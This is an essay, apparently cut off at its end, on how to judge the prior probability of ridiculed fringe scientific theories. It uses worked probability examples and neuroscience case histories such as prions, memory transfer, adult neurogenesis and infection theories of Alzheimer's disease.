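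The journalist Matt Kaplan collects similar stories in a 2026 book. In *I Told You So!*, an essay introducing the book, he explains that during the Covid-19 pandemic researchers kept asking him not to print what they had just told him because they feared their supervisors, their funders or ridicule from colleagues. He looked for precedents and found many, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in the 1840s that doctors could prevent deadly infections after childbirth by washing their hands. A modern parallel in the book is Katalin Karikó, whose employers demoted her before her work on mRNA led to Covid-19 vaccines.

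These stories are good evidence that scientists sometimes treat colleagues badly, but they bear less directly on priors. Karikó's funders mostly doubted that her work would be useful, which is different from thinking a theory is false. Gradowski concludes only that fringe theories "can and sometimes do" anticipate scientific revolutions, and New Humanist's *A book by Matt Kaplan tells the stories of the scientists* denies that the lesson is "that all outsiders are correct". Neither claims that ridiculed theories are usually right. Gradowski's conclusion is sound and rules out a prior of zero, but it is equally consistent with priors of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000.

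### What memory does to the base rate

The stories can't narrow that range because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded and are remembered. Suppose scientists have proposed 1,000 fringe theories, of which 10 are true. Suppose also that textbooks and journalists still discuss 90% of the true theories and 2% of the false ones, perhaps because those false ones failed spectacularly.

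| | Proposed | Remembered | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| True theories | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| False theories | 990 | about 20 | about 970 |
| Share that are true | 1% | 31% | 0.1% |

Someone who judges by the theories they have heard of would conclude that nearly a third of fringe theories succeed, when the real figure is 1%. A true theory is 45 times as likely to be remembered as a false one (0.9 / 0.02), so the odds that a theory is true are 45 to 99 among remembered theories, compared with 1 to 99 among all fringe theories.

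The percentages are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. The share of remembered theories that are true would be about 8% if people remembered 10% of the false ones, and about 82% if they remembered 0.2%. A reader would therefore have to know what share of the false theories people had forgotten to correct for the bias.

Books about vindicated scientists apply a further filter. Kaplan's collection includes only people who were ridiculed for being right, so it can't show how often ridiculed scientists turn out to be right. *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists* has the reverse problem. It gathers beliefs held since 1900 by eminent researchers that most of their contemporaries thought completely misguided and that never caught on. It leaves out the ones that later proved true, so it can't supply a base rate either.

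A historian who wants a useful count of vindicated theories would need to choose which theories to include before checking how they turned out. For example, the historian could take every unorthodox proposal submitted to one journal in 1950 and follow each to the present day.

### Two probabilities that sound alike

Even people with accurate memories can easily confuse the probability that a true theory was ridiculed with the probability that a ridiculed theory is true. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 theories are true, and that scientists ridiculed 8 of the true ones and 792 of the 990 false ones. A true theory then had an 80% chance of being ridiculed, but only 8 of the 800 ridiculed theories are true. That is 1%, the same as the share among all 1,000.

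Scientists in this example ridiculed true and false theories at the same rate, so ridicule doesn't change the probability that a theory is true. It would be evidence for a theory only if scientists ridiculed true theories more often than false ones. If they have any ability to spot bad ideas, they should ridicule false theories more often. If they ridiculed 6 of the true theories and 792 of the false ones, the share of ridiculed theories that are true would fall to about 0.75%.

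The physicist Ted Bunn, in the 2008 blog post *They laughed at Galileo*, says that even if the establishment sometimes ridicules a lone genius, it doesn't follow that the people it ridicules are lone geniuses. He quotes Carl Sagan's remark that they also laughed at Bozo the Clown. He adds that the establishment almost never ridicules a lone genius in modern science, and that continental drift is about the only example he can think of, though he admits to knowing "essentially nothing" about its history.

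Bunn also mentions true theories that scientists welcomed, which stories of persecution leave out. Physicists, for example, recognised Einstein's ideas as important almost immediately. Any estimate of how often a field rejects true theories has to include such cases. If a field welcomed 90 true theories and ridiculed 10, it ridiculed 10% of the true theories, but a book about those 10 could make rejection look normal.

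### Checking ten names on a list

The stories themselves also need checking. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a list of vindicated mavericks that was spreading online. He compared each entry with biographies and other accounts he could find, then gave two of them a full point and another two half a point.

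| Entry | Claim on the list | What Alexander found | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius | Colleagues thought charged atoms in solutions a crazy idea | His examiners were unconvinced, but top chemists were eager to work with him | 0 |
| Alfvén | Astronomers derided his emphasis on plasma physics | They ignored him for about thirty years | 1 |
| Baird | The Royal Society called his television a swindle | Witnesses seem to have been amazed | 0 |
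| Bakker | Everyone thought dinosaurs were cold-blooded | He learned otherwise from his professor at Yale | 0 |
| Bardeen and Brattain | Their boss blocked their transistor work | The list itself admits mixing up two stories | 0 |
| Bretz | Geologists scorned his theory of a giant ancient flood | Basically right | 1 |
| Chandrasekhar | Arthur Eddington discredited his work on black holes | Other leading physicists quietly backed him, and he won many honours | ½ |
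| Chladni | Scientists dismissed meteorites as superstition | Opinion turned in his favour within about ten years | ½ |
| Crick and Watson | Superiors told them to stop their DNA research | The cause was academic politics | 0 |
| Doppler | Physicists bitterly opposed his theory of light | Short biographies mention no such opposition | 0 |

The total is 3 out of 10, and Alexander concludes that only about a third of the entries fit the pattern. The other scientists mostly faced only brief doubt, kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or belonged to a sizeable minority. He guesses that recognition took ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. Bill Beatty, who compiled the list, published a response, and Alexander answered it. Beatty had already conceded part of the point in the list, which describes both the transistor pair and the DNA pair as "not ridiculed".

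The check relies on one person's judgment of only ten cases, often based on short online biographies, and the scores depend on what counts as ridicule. If we treat the result as 3 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval for the share of successes in the whole list runs from about 7% to 65%. Alexander didn't pick out weak entries, though, because he started at the top of a roughly alphabetical list.

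The verdict on Doppler seems weakly supported. According to the list, physicists resisted his theory as applied to light until an astronomer confirmed it in 1868. Part of Alexander's reply is that Doppler had someone play a trumpet on a train, but that tested the theory only for sound.

The ten-year average is probably too short as well, because it covers only scientists whom the field has already recognised. It includes a theory from 1990 that was accepted in 2000, but not yet one from 1990 that will be accepted in 2060. The average also depends on which event counts as recognition. J Harlen Bretz proposed the flood in 1923, and his wait was about thirty years if it ended in the 1950s, when the theory was vindicated according to the list, or 56 years if it ended when he received the Geological Society of America's Penrose Medal in 1979.

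Alexander's check still matters for base rates. A historian who had counted all ten entries as vindicated fringe theories would have to cut the count to about three, and any base rate calculated from it would fall in proportion. But the check doesn't show how many false theories there were.

Alexander concludes more broadly that scientific consensus is remarkably reliable, but he worries that this view can't be falsified, because he can credit consensus whenever a field corrects its own mistake and dismiss anyone who disagrees with everyone as a crackpot. He also admits that he might be choosing experts who agree with him. The worry is fair, and predictions recorded before a dispute was settled would test his view better than his memory of past disputes.

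### True theories that nobody tests

The astronomer Avi Loeb accepts that stories of vindication are a biased sample, but argues in Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* that the bias also hides good ideas. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's rules of heredity for three decades before two botanists rediscovered them. Loeb thinks that for each idea that barely survived like this, many others must never have come to anyone's attention.

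Gradowski uses a similar argument to answer the objection that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail. She says we can't infer much from those failures, because a theory that nobody takes seriously gets little research, so it is unlikely to succeed even if it is true.

Neglect can change the calculation. Suppose we know of 10 successes among the 1,000 fringe theories, but scientists have tested only a quarter of the true ones. Then 40 of the theories are true, and the base rate is 4% instead of 1%. After an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 10, the posterior is 29% with the higher prior, compared with 9% with the lower one. A reader who ignores neglect could therefore badly underestimate the probability that a theory is true.

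Neglect would have to be extreme, though, to make the average fringe theory a good bet. 500 of the 1,000 would be true only if scientists had tested just 1 in 50 of the true ones. Nobody can measure the fraction actually tested, because that would require counting true theories that nobody has recognised. The 30 hidden truths in the example are also mixed in with 960 false theories. Neglect might explain why a true theory lacks evidence, but untested false theories lack it too.

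The argument is also no defense of theories that failed after getting attention. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and a colleague announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures. Many laboratories tried to repeat the result, and almost all failed. When the chemist Linus Pauling promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, the Mayo Clinic ran trials and found no benefit. Hook (2021) gives both cases in *Scientific Dissent* in reply to a claim that scientists automatically dismiss minority views.

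A failed test is strong evidence against a theory only if the test would probably have detected a real effect. Since the 19th century, biologists had scorned the idea that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and experiments such as attaching magnets to carrier pigeons seemed to support them. Gradowski cites six publications between 1927 and 1966 in connection with such failed experiments. Then Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel used electric coils to shift the direction of magnetic north around captive robins, and the robins changed the direction in which they tried to migrate.

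Several failed experiments can be weaker evidence against an effect than one failed experiment that was likely to detect it. Suppose each earlier test had an 80% chance of missing a real magnetic sense in birds, and a 95% chance of finding nothing if birds had no such sense. One failure multiplies the odds that the sense exists by 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.84, so six independent failures reduce the odds to about 36% of their original value. A single failure in a test that would miss a real effect only 10% of the time would reduce them to about 11%.

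Gradowski adds that most mainstream theories eventually fail too. That is a reason to be less confident in what neuroscientists now believe about memory or consciousness. But it makes any particular fringe theory only slightly more probable, because the probability lost by the mainstream view is divided among all the alternatives.

### Resistance and premature discovery

The sociologist Bernard Barber studied resistance to discoveries more systematically in a 1961 *Science* article, "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery". He traced it to existing theories, preferences about method, religious beliefs, professional standing and the divisions between specialties. Barber cautioned that evidence of resistance does not show that scientists resist discoveries more often than they accept them. His examples explain how a field can come to reject a true theory, but they don't measure how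 often this happens.

In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent offered a more specific explanation. In Hook's slightly reworded version, a claim is premature if no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. Stent thought scientists were right to ignore such claims because there would otherwise be too many to deal with. The chemist Michael Polanyi agreed, even though his field had wrongly rejected one of his own theories. He thought the rejection had been appropriate and that a field could not keep out cranks without sometimes making such mistakes.

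A theory is premature if it doesn't connect to the accepted knowledge of its time, so both true and false theories can be premature. In 1934 Ida Noddack suggested that Enrico Fermi's team might have split the atomic nucleus. She was right, but physicists ignored her suggestion. Hook cites it, along with the proposal that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, as a premature claim that was later accepted. Pauling's triple-stranded model of DNA also clashed with accepted knowledge, and it was wrong. Someone who knew only that these ideas were premature could not have told which were correct.

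The history of DNA shows how a premature claim can become credible. In 1944 Oswald Avery's team reported that extracts of DNA could change the inherited traits of bacteria. Other microbiologists soon repeated the result. A leading protein chemist objected that traces of protein in the extract might be responsible, although enzymes that destroyed protein had not stopped the effect. Most geneticists neither accepted nor rejected the finding, because they studied higher organisms and could do little with it. Within a decade the double helix suggested how genes could copy themselves, and many of these geneticists accepted the finding.

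Continental drift followed a similar course over a longer period. A geologist in 1930 who thought drift improbable could have been reasoning well from the available evidence, since nobody had a convincing mechanism. The discovery of seafloor spreading later connected drift to other knowledge, which should have raised its probability sharply. This doesn't excuse the ridicule, because a geologist could have given drift a low probability and still published papers on it.

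Hook believes that scientists have very good reasons for dismissing minority views, even in the rare cases where the view turns out to be right. That seems too generous. The doctors who rejected Semmelweis had data on infections, and according to Publishers Weekly's *I Told You So!*, many were unwilling to accept that they had caused so many deaths. Hook is more convincing when he denies that dismissal is automatic. Henry Bauer, the chemist who had claimed it was, partly concedes the point in *A Reply to Ernest Hook*, suggesting that "routinely" might have been a better word.

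### Outsiders and insiders

Gradowski and Alexander disagree about who produces successful unorthodox ideas. Gradowski finds that nearly all the vindicated theories she has studied began with someone outside the field or outside any institution. Alexander thinks the people who overturn a consensus are usually well-credentialed insiders who act fairly soon after the evidence appears.

Their own examples don't settle the matter. Wegener was clearly an outsider to geology. Semmelweis, whom Gradowski also counts, was an assistant in obstetrics at a Vienna hospital, which makes him a junior insider on childbed fever. Wiltschko was a doctoral student working with his professor. Of the four scientists Alexander credited, about two were insiders and two outsiders. Bretz was a geologist writing about geology, and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar was an astrophysicist writing about stars. Ernst Chladni was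 known mainly for work on sound, and Hannes Alfvén brought plasma physics into a field concerned mostly with gravity.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. An outsider may propose a theory and insiders may later provide the evidence that persuades the field, as happened with continental drift. Alexander himself had noticed something similar two years earlier in Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*. He observed that credible contrarians often have real expertise acquired outside the field they criticise, and predicted that when they win, the field will celebrate its own members and remember the contrarians for their mistakes. If so, histories written by insiders will undercount outsiders.

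Gradowski's sample instead leans toward outsiders. One of the seven norms she uses to measure how fringe a theory is concerns whether its proposer has the relevant training. An outsider's theory therefore counts as more fringe, and a collection of vindicated fringe theories will tend to include outsiders. She acknowledges that several features of the successful cases are already part of her account of fringe theories.

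Even if outsiders produced most of the vindicated theories, an outsider's theory could still deserve a lower prior than an insider's. Suppose outsiders proposed 900 fringe theories, of which 6 were true, and insiders proposed 100, of which 4 were true. Outsiders would have produced 60% of the true theories, but an insider's theory would be six times as likely to be true, at 4% against 0.7%. Outsiders may well propose far more theories than insiders, since anyone can be an outsider.

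## What became of fringe ideas in neuroscience

Scientists once dismissed the ideas that a protein can be infectious, that rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins much later, and that birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field. They now accept all three. Most neuroscientists still reject the idea that an injection can carry a memory from one animal to another. Researchers remain divided over whether adult humans grow new neurons and whether infections help cause Alzheimer's disease.

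This list is hand-picked, so its share of successes can't serve as a base rate. The cases are more useful for asking whether the early evidence looked any better at the time for the ideas that succeeded than for those that failed.

### Infectious proteins

Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats that can spread between animals. Researchers assumed a slow-acting virus caused it. Every infectious agent they knew of needed DNA or RNA to multiply, and nobody knew how a protein could make more of itself.

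The first hint came in 1967, when Tikvah Alper's team in London found that ultraviolet light strong enough to destroy DNA or RNA left the scrapie agent infectious. In 1982 the American neurologist Stanley Prusiner reported that the agent needed a protein to infect animals, and that five treatments that attack DNA and RNA failed to inactivate it. He named it a prion. These results fitted either a pure protein or a very small virus with a tough coat, and Prusiner acknowledged that he could not rule out a little DNA or RNA inside the prion.

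Researchers then traced the protein to a gene that healthy animals also carry. Healthy brains contain the protein too, which seemed to count against the theory. Prusiner proposed that the protein can fold into a second shape, and that misfolded copies make normal copies misfold. If so, an animal without the gene should have nothing for prions to convert. In 1993 a team led by Charles Weissmann in Zurich infected mice that lacked the gene. These mice still had no symptoms after 13 months, while ordinary mice died within six.

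Some sceptics replied that a virus might need the protein to enter cells, which would also explain why mice without it stayed healthy. That became harder to argue in 2010, when researchers grew the protein in bacteria, mixed it with RNA from healthy mice and a lipid, and used the mixture to cause prion disease in normal mice. Most of the field had accepted prions long before then, and Prusiner won a Nobel Prize in 1997.

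### Taste aversion after a long delay

Psychologists in the 1950s taught that an animal connects two events only if they happen close together, and that it can learn to connect almost any signal with almost any outcome. John Garcia, an American psychologist who studied the effects of radiation, found exceptions to both rules in rats. *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (Garcia, 1981) is his combative later account of how journals received the work.

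In a 1955 experiment, three groups of rats drank sweetened water and three drank plain water around the time they were exposed to radiation. The rats that had drunk sweetened water later avoided it, and higher doses of radiation produced stronger aversions. The rats that had drunk plain water did not avoid sweetened water, so radiation sickness alone did not cause the aversion.

Garcia and Robert Koelling ran a stronger test in 1966. When thirsty rats licked a spout, they got either a sweet taste or a click and a flash of light. The experimenters then punished drinking with a shock to the feet or with illness from X-rays. Shocked rats learned to avoid the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, and sick rats did the opposite. Each cue worked with one punishment and failed with the other, so a faint cue or a weak punishment could not explain the result. In a companion experiment, rats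 drank sweet water and then received a drug that made them ill. Delaying the drug by up to 30 minutes barely weakened the aversion.

Several journals rejected the paper on cues, and two rejected the one on delays. Garcia recalls that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few. His group redid both experiments in a different form. In the cue experiment, they replaced the original pair of cues with the size and taste of food pellets. In the delay experiment, they injected vitamin B1 into rats that were deficient in it after the rats had a sweet drink, and the rats came to drink more of the sweet liquid. Journals that had rejected the original papers promptly accepted the new ones in 1967 and 1968.

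The dispute was therefore fairly short. Garcia was an established researcher whose group had already published about 20 papers on radiation, and reviewers resisted mainly because the results contradicted accepted theory. Critics suggested that the shocks differed too much from illness for a fair comparison, but other researchers varied the shocks to imitate the timing and intensity of illness and got the same result. Researchers also found similar aversions in coyotes, hawks and children.

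The effect is now a routine laboratory tool. In an experiment in *Deletion of Stk11 and Fos in mouse BLA projection neurons*, mice drank a saccharin solution for 30 minutes and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Two days later they drank 23% as much saccharin as before. Mice that had also received a drug that stops cells making new RNA in part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and aversion, drank 80% as much. The theory that RNA stores memories predicts this difference, but so does the synaptic theory, because cells need new RNA to build the proteins that strengthen synapses.

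### Magnetic orientation in birds

Biologists had good reasons to doubt that animals have a magnetic sense. Gradowski notes that the Earth's field is about 100,000 times weaker than an MRI scanner's, and that nobody knew how an animal could turn it into nerve signals. In the 1950s, biologists discovered that birds can steer by the sun and the stars, which seemed to leave little for a magnetic sense to explain.

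When Merkel and Wiltschko used coils to shift magnetic north in 1966, their robins turned with it. This was a better test than attaching a magnet to a pigeon, because a magnet might disturb a bird for some other reason, or fail to disturb one that was using the sun. With coils, nothing was attached to the bird, and researchers could predict which way it should turn if it was using the magnetic field. Many biologists were still very sceptical.

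Later work explained why earlier tests had failed to detect a magnetic compass in birds. In 1971 William Keeton of Cornell University reported that magnets disoriented homing pigeons under cloud but usually not in sunshine. Pigeons that can see the sun apparently don't need the magnetic compass, so tests on clear days were likely to miss it. In 2014 a German team showed that robins in huts on a city campus could not use their magnetic compass until the researchers screened out radio noise from electrical equipment. Researchers could check both explanations, which might otherwise have sounded like excuses, by testing pigeons on cloudy days and robins inside grounded metal screens.

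Biologists accepted the magnetic sense without a settled mechanism, and they still don't have one. The leading candidate is a light-sensitive protein in the eye, but nobody has shown conclusively that birds use it as a compass.

### Memory transfer by brain extracts

#### Trained flatworms

Memory transfer did not start out as a fringe theory. In the 1950s, biologists had just learned how much information DNA can hold, and the view that synapses store memories was only beginning to spread. A reader in 1960 could reasonably have given a molecular theory of memory a much higher prior than most neuroscientists would today.

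Evans (2026), in *Are Memories Transferable — or Edible?*, describes experiments by James McConnell, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. McConnell repeatedly paired a bright light with an electric shock until planarians, a kind of flatworm, seemed to scrunch up at the light alone. He then cut trained worms in half and reported that even worms that regrew from headless tails still responded to the light. Finally, he fed trained worms to untrained ones, which seemed to respond to the light from the start.

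Other laboratories soon added evidence that RNA was responsible. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) describes a 1961 experiment in which Corning and John bathed headless trained worms in an enzyme that breaks down RNA, and the worms lost the memory. In 1966 Jacobson's team injected untrained worms with RNA from trained ones and saw the response without further training. RNA from worms that had received the same number of lights and shocks, but not consistently paired, had no such effect. This counts against the idea that the shocks merely made the worms jumpy.

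#### Rats and scotophobin

In 1965 four laboratories reported memory transfer in rodents. In one experiment, Babich and colleagues trained rats to approach a food cup when they heard a click, and RNA from those rats' brains seemed to make untrained rats do the same. *Attempts to Transfer Learning in Rats with Extracts Containing Ribonucleic Acid* (Byrne, Samuel and colleagues, 1966) reports five attempts to repeat this experiment or a version that added a light. Babich's team supplied extra details of the procedure, and four of the attempts used the same strain of rat from the same supplier. Donors received 200 rewarded trials a day for four days, and the chemist who extracted the RNA did not know which rats had been trained. None of the attempts found a transfer. A sixth, with ground-up whole brain instead of RNA, also failed and left many of the recipients uncoordinated.

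Later that year Byrne and 22 other researchers from several laboratories reported their failures in a joint letter to *Science*. Some groups still found an effect. Rosenblatt replicated the click experiment, but Byrne and colleagues point out that the difference in behaviour was much smaller than in the original. By one count in 1971, about half of the rodent studies had found a transfer. Chance alone would produce far fewer, so either some of the transfers were real or many of the studies had problems such as poor controls or selective publication.

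Georges Ungar, a pharmacologist, thought the carrier was a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. In his experiments, an enzyme that cuts up peptides stopped the transfer, but an enzyme that breaks down RNA did not. The flatworm experiments suggested the opposite, so it would be a mistake to count all the positive studies as support for one theory. Ungar proposed that the peptide might travel attached to RNA, which could reconcile some of the results but also made the theory harder to refute.

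Ungar's team isolated a peptide of 15 amino acids from the brains of rodents that had learned to avoid the dark. They named it scotophobin, from the Greek for "fear of the dark". *Nature* published their paper with editorial doubts alongside it, according to The Scientist's *A Brief History Of Dubious Science*. Another researcher injected synthetic scotophobin into hundreds of goldfish. Science News' *Learning and memory transfer* reported that the fish came to fear the dark, but only briefly. A later update added that neuroscientists eventually discredited the idea.

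#### Dismissal and a second look

Critics of memory transfer reported contrary results and also attacked the experiments that supported it, which Colaço calls a defeater strategy in *Rip it up and start again* (2018). For example, they objected that McConnell's cannibalism studies lacked proper controls (Hackenberg, *The Worm that Wouldn't Die*). At most, this strategy lowers an experiment's likelihood ratio to 1, which undoes the increase in belief that the experiment produced. Lowering belief below the prior takes failed tests, such as those of Byrne's team.

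Gershman thinks neuroscientists treated the flatworm work unfairly. He counts only a handful of published attempts to repeat the flatworm transfer, one of which failed, and says the unreliable rat studies damaged the reputation of the worm studies. He also finds it hard to believe that none of the hundreds of results on memory transfer are real. The number of results is weaker evidence if many of the studies had the same flaw.

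Gershman's laboratory at Harvard then tried to repeat Jacobson's worm training. In April 2026 the team reported that the worms did not learn to respond to light. The team had tested about 12 strains, tried different stimuli, and even collected worms from the Michigan waters where McConnell had found his. It never got as far as testing a transfer. Evans notes that at least 36 laboratories had once reported training planarians successfully.

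One explanation, from team member Maddie Snyder, is that researchers in the 1960s judged the worms' movements inconsistently and counted ordinary turns as scrunches. The worms might also have changed since then, but Gershman considers that unlikely. The failure is not a direct test of memory transfer, but if the worms in the 1960s never learned anything, the apparent transfers must have had another cause. The failure also shows why 36 agreeing laboratories may deserve much less weight than 36 independent tests, since the laboratories all had to judge by eye when a worm had scrunched.

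### RNA transfer in sea slugs

In 2018 a team led by David Glanzman at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported memory transfer in *Aplysia*, a sea slug whose simple nervous system neuroscientists have studied for decades. Repeated shocks to the tail sensitize the slug, making it react more strongly to later touches. After a light touch to its siphon, a tube through which it expels water, it keeps the siphon withdrawn for longer. The team's paper, *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues, 2018), tested whether RNA could pass on this change.

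The trained donors withdrew their siphons for 56 seconds on average, compared with about 1 second for untrained slugs. For each injection, the team extracted RNA from the nervous systems of four or five donors. A day after the injections, seven slugs given RNA from trained donors withdrew their siphons for 38 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds for seven slugs given RNA from untrained donors. The person timing the responses did not know how each animal had been treated.

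The team also looked for a mechanism by injecting some recipients with a drug that blocks DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes a cell uses. Seven slugs that received the drug after RNA from trained donors withdrew for 1.4 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for three that received the same RNA without the drug. In laboratory dishes, RNA from trained slugs made sensory neurons fire more readily, as training does, but did not affect motor neurons. It did not significantly change the average strength of synapses between the two types of neuron, but 5 of the 32 treated synapses strengthened by more than 150%, and none of the 57 comparison synapses did.

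The groups were small, but these differences are too large to attribute easily to chance. It is less clear that the RNA carried a memory. In *Slug Life*, Neuroskeptic points out that sensitization is not specific to one stimulus, because the shocks make a reflex respond more strongly to any touch. Neuroskeptic also complains that the team did not show that the injected RNA entered cells.

Another plausible rival explanation is that the RNA might carry an alarm signal from stressed animals, since the trained donors had received strong electric shocks and the untrained donors had not. Jacobson could check for something similar in flatworms by giving them unpaired lights and shocks. That control is not available here, because shocks alone produce sensitization.

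In The Scientist's *RNA Moves a Memory from One Snail to Another*, Glanzman speculates that RNA triggers changes in the nuclei of neurons and that those changes store the memory. He does not claim that the RNA itself stores it, and he expected most of his colleagues to find even this role for RNA "extremely improbable". *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, a review sympathetic to molecular theories of memory, agrees that the study established neither RNA nor DNA methylation as the storage mechanism.

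No independent laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the slug experiment. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a 2026 review, still lists finding experimental support for a mechanism as a key challenge for molecular theories of memory.

The closest related work is on the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 2021, Coleen Murphy's laboratory at Princeton University reported that worms could learn to avoid a harmful bacterium by eating ground-up worms that had already learned to avoid it. Her team traced the effect to a specific small RNA and virus-like particles that carry it between worms. This mechanism is more detailed than any proposed in the 1960s. But an RNA that makes worms avoid one common pathogen may not be able to store arbitrary memories, such as which way to turn in a maze.

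Other laboratories have tested the Murphy laboratory's related claim that worms pass the learned avoidance to their descendants, and their results conflict. Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025), in *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, could not consistently find the effect beyond the first generation of offspring. Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*, followed the original conditions and found a weaker effect that lasted into the second generation. MacNeil (2025), in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*, concludes that the evidence for inheritance is growing. Even if MacNeil is right, evidence for inheritance only indirectly supports transfer between adult worms.

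### New neurons in the adult human brain

For most of the 20th century, neuroscientists taught that mammals stop making neurons around birth. In the 1960s Joseph Altman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology injected adult rats with radioactive thymidine, a component of DNA that cells take up when they prepare to divide. He later found labelled cells that looked like neurons, some of them in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Few people were convinced. Glial cells, which support neurons, also divide in adults and could be hard to tell apart from small neurons under the microscopes of the time.

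Pasko Rakic of Yale University raised the most influential objection in 1985, when he reported on twelve adult rhesus monkeys that had received radioactive thymidine between three days and six years before their deaths. He found no heavily labelled cell with the shape of a neuron. Rakic suggested that primates might need a stable set of neurons to keep what they learn over a long life. His work gave even someone who believed Altman a reason to set a lower prior for new neurons in adult humans than in adult rats.

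Opinion shifted in the 1990s as better labels made it easier to identify neurons. In 1998 Peter Eriksson, Fred Gage and colleagues found new neurons in the hippocampus of five people who had received a similar label during cancer treatment. A year later Rakic's laboratory reported new neurons in the hippocampus of adult macaques, although he continued to doubt claims about other parts of the primate brain.

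In 2018, however, two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether adult humans grow new neurons in the hippocampus. Shawn Sorrells and colleagues found that young neurons there became much rarer in the first years of life, and found none in adults. Maura Boldrini and colleagues examined the brains of 28 people who had died aged 14 to 79 and found thousands of immature neurons even in the oldest. Both teams relied on proteins that mark young neurons. Those proteins can break down before the brain is preserved, which would hide new neurons, and other cells sometimes make them, which would produce false positives.

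Researchers then sequenced the RNA in individual cell nuclei to see which genes each cell was using, but this did not settle the matter at first. *Therapeutic modulation of neurogenesis to improve hippocampal plasticity and cognition in aging* describes three large studies, two of which found immature neurons and one of which did not. *A Single-Cell Perspective on Remapping Human Adult Neurogenesis and Its Clinical Implications* covers another study, which found a group of immature neurons among 22,119 nuclei from four people aged 67 to 92. That study relied on genes that mark new neurons in mice and monkeys, so it could have missed features unique to humans.

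Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers sort the cells. *Survey of transcriptome analyses of hippocampal neurogenesis* notes that three studies found no distinct group of immature neurons when software sorted the cells without guidance. A fourth study trained software on examples of known cell types and found immature neurons at every age. Unguided sorting can easily miss a few rare cells by placing them in a larger group. But software trained on examples may also pick out older neurons that look young.

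Stronger evidence came in 2025, when a Swedish team looked for the dividing cells that produce neurons. *The Neurogenic Niche*, a 2026 review, says the team found them in the adult human hippocampus, with patterns of gene activity like those of cells that make neurons during development. An old neuron with some youthful features would not explain dividing cells. The finding makes it likely that at least some adults produce new neurons. It does not show how many they produce or whether the new neurons matter for memory, which much of the original disagreement was about.

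### Infection and Alzheimer's disease

Most research on Alzheimer's disease has focused on plaques of the protein amyloid and tangles of another protein, tau. An obvious objection to the idea that an infection could start the disease was that most people infected with the main candidate, herpes simplex virus type 1 (HSV-1), never develop Alzheimer's. HSV-1 causes cold sores and infects most people at some point.

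The early evidence came from brain tissue. *HSV-1 as a Potential Driver of Alzheimer's Disease* cites a finding that 72% of the virus's DNA in Alzheimer's brains lay in or near plaques, compared with 24% in normal brains. This fits the theory, but normal brains have fewer plaques for viral DNA to lie in or near. The virus could also reach plaques after they form, or a diseased brain could be worse at controlling it.

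Medical records seem to provide much stronger evidence. *Herpes simplex virus infection and Alzheimer's disease* describes a Taiwanese study in which people over 50 with a newly diagnosed herpes infection were 2.56 times as likely to develop dementia as others of the same age. Infected people who took antiviral drugs had a 91% lower risk than those who didn't.

The second figure is suspiciously large. If the drugs only removed the extra risk linked to a diagnosed infection, they would cut patients' risk from 2.56 times that of people with no diagnosis to the same level, a fall of 61%. A 91% fall would leave treated patients with less than a quarter of the undiagnosed group's risk. The drugs might have suppressed hidden infections that the comparison group also had, but it seems more likely that treated patients differed from untreated ones in other ways, such as general health or how carefully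 they looked after themselves.

#### Shingles vaccines

Natural experiments can avoid much of this problem. Wales introduced a shingles vaccine in 2013 and offered it only to people born on or after 2 September 1933. People born a week before that date were almost identical to people born a week after it, but almost none of the older group received the vaccine, compared with nearly half of the younger group. *Charting the research frontier for viral infections, immunomodulation, and dementia* reports that vaccination reduced new dementia diagnoses by about 20% over seven years. An Australian study with a similar birth-date cutoff also found fewer diagnoses.

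These studies are good evidence that the vaccine prevents or delays some dementia diagnoses, but weaker evidence that infections cause Alzheimer's disease. Shingles comes from a different herpes virus, and the studies counted all kinds of dementia. *Charting the research frontier for viral infections, immunomodulation, and dementia* also notes that other vaccines have similar associations with dementia, which could mean that vaccination helps through a general effect on the immune system. If so, we would expect the Welsh result even if no virus causes Alzheimer's.

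#### The antiviral trial

The paper *Antiviral therapy* reports a randomised trial that tested the herpes theory more directly. According to its abstract, researchers gave 120 people either a high dose of the antiviral drug valacyclovir or a placebo. All participants had antibodies to HSV-1 or the related virus HSV-2, and had either mild Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems with biological signs of Alzheimer's. After 78 weeks, the valacyclovir group's scores on a standard test of thinking and memory had worsened by 3.91 points more than the placebo group's (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 6.8).

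*Charting the research frontier for viral infections, immunomodulation, and dementia* calls the trial a null result, but the interval lies entirely on the side of harm. *Viral infection states, immune control, and adult cognition*, a 2026 review, gives almost the same figures as the abstract. With only 60 people in each group, it would be hasty to conclude that the drug speeds up the disease, but it probably doesn't slow the disease at this stage.

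If an active herpes infection keeps driving the disease after symptoms appear, an antiviral drug should help, so the trial is strong evidence against that version of the infection theory. The trial barely changes the odds that infection starts the damage decades earlier, because treatment at this stage might then be too late. To test that version, researchers would need to treat people long before they had symptoms.

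### How the early evidence compared
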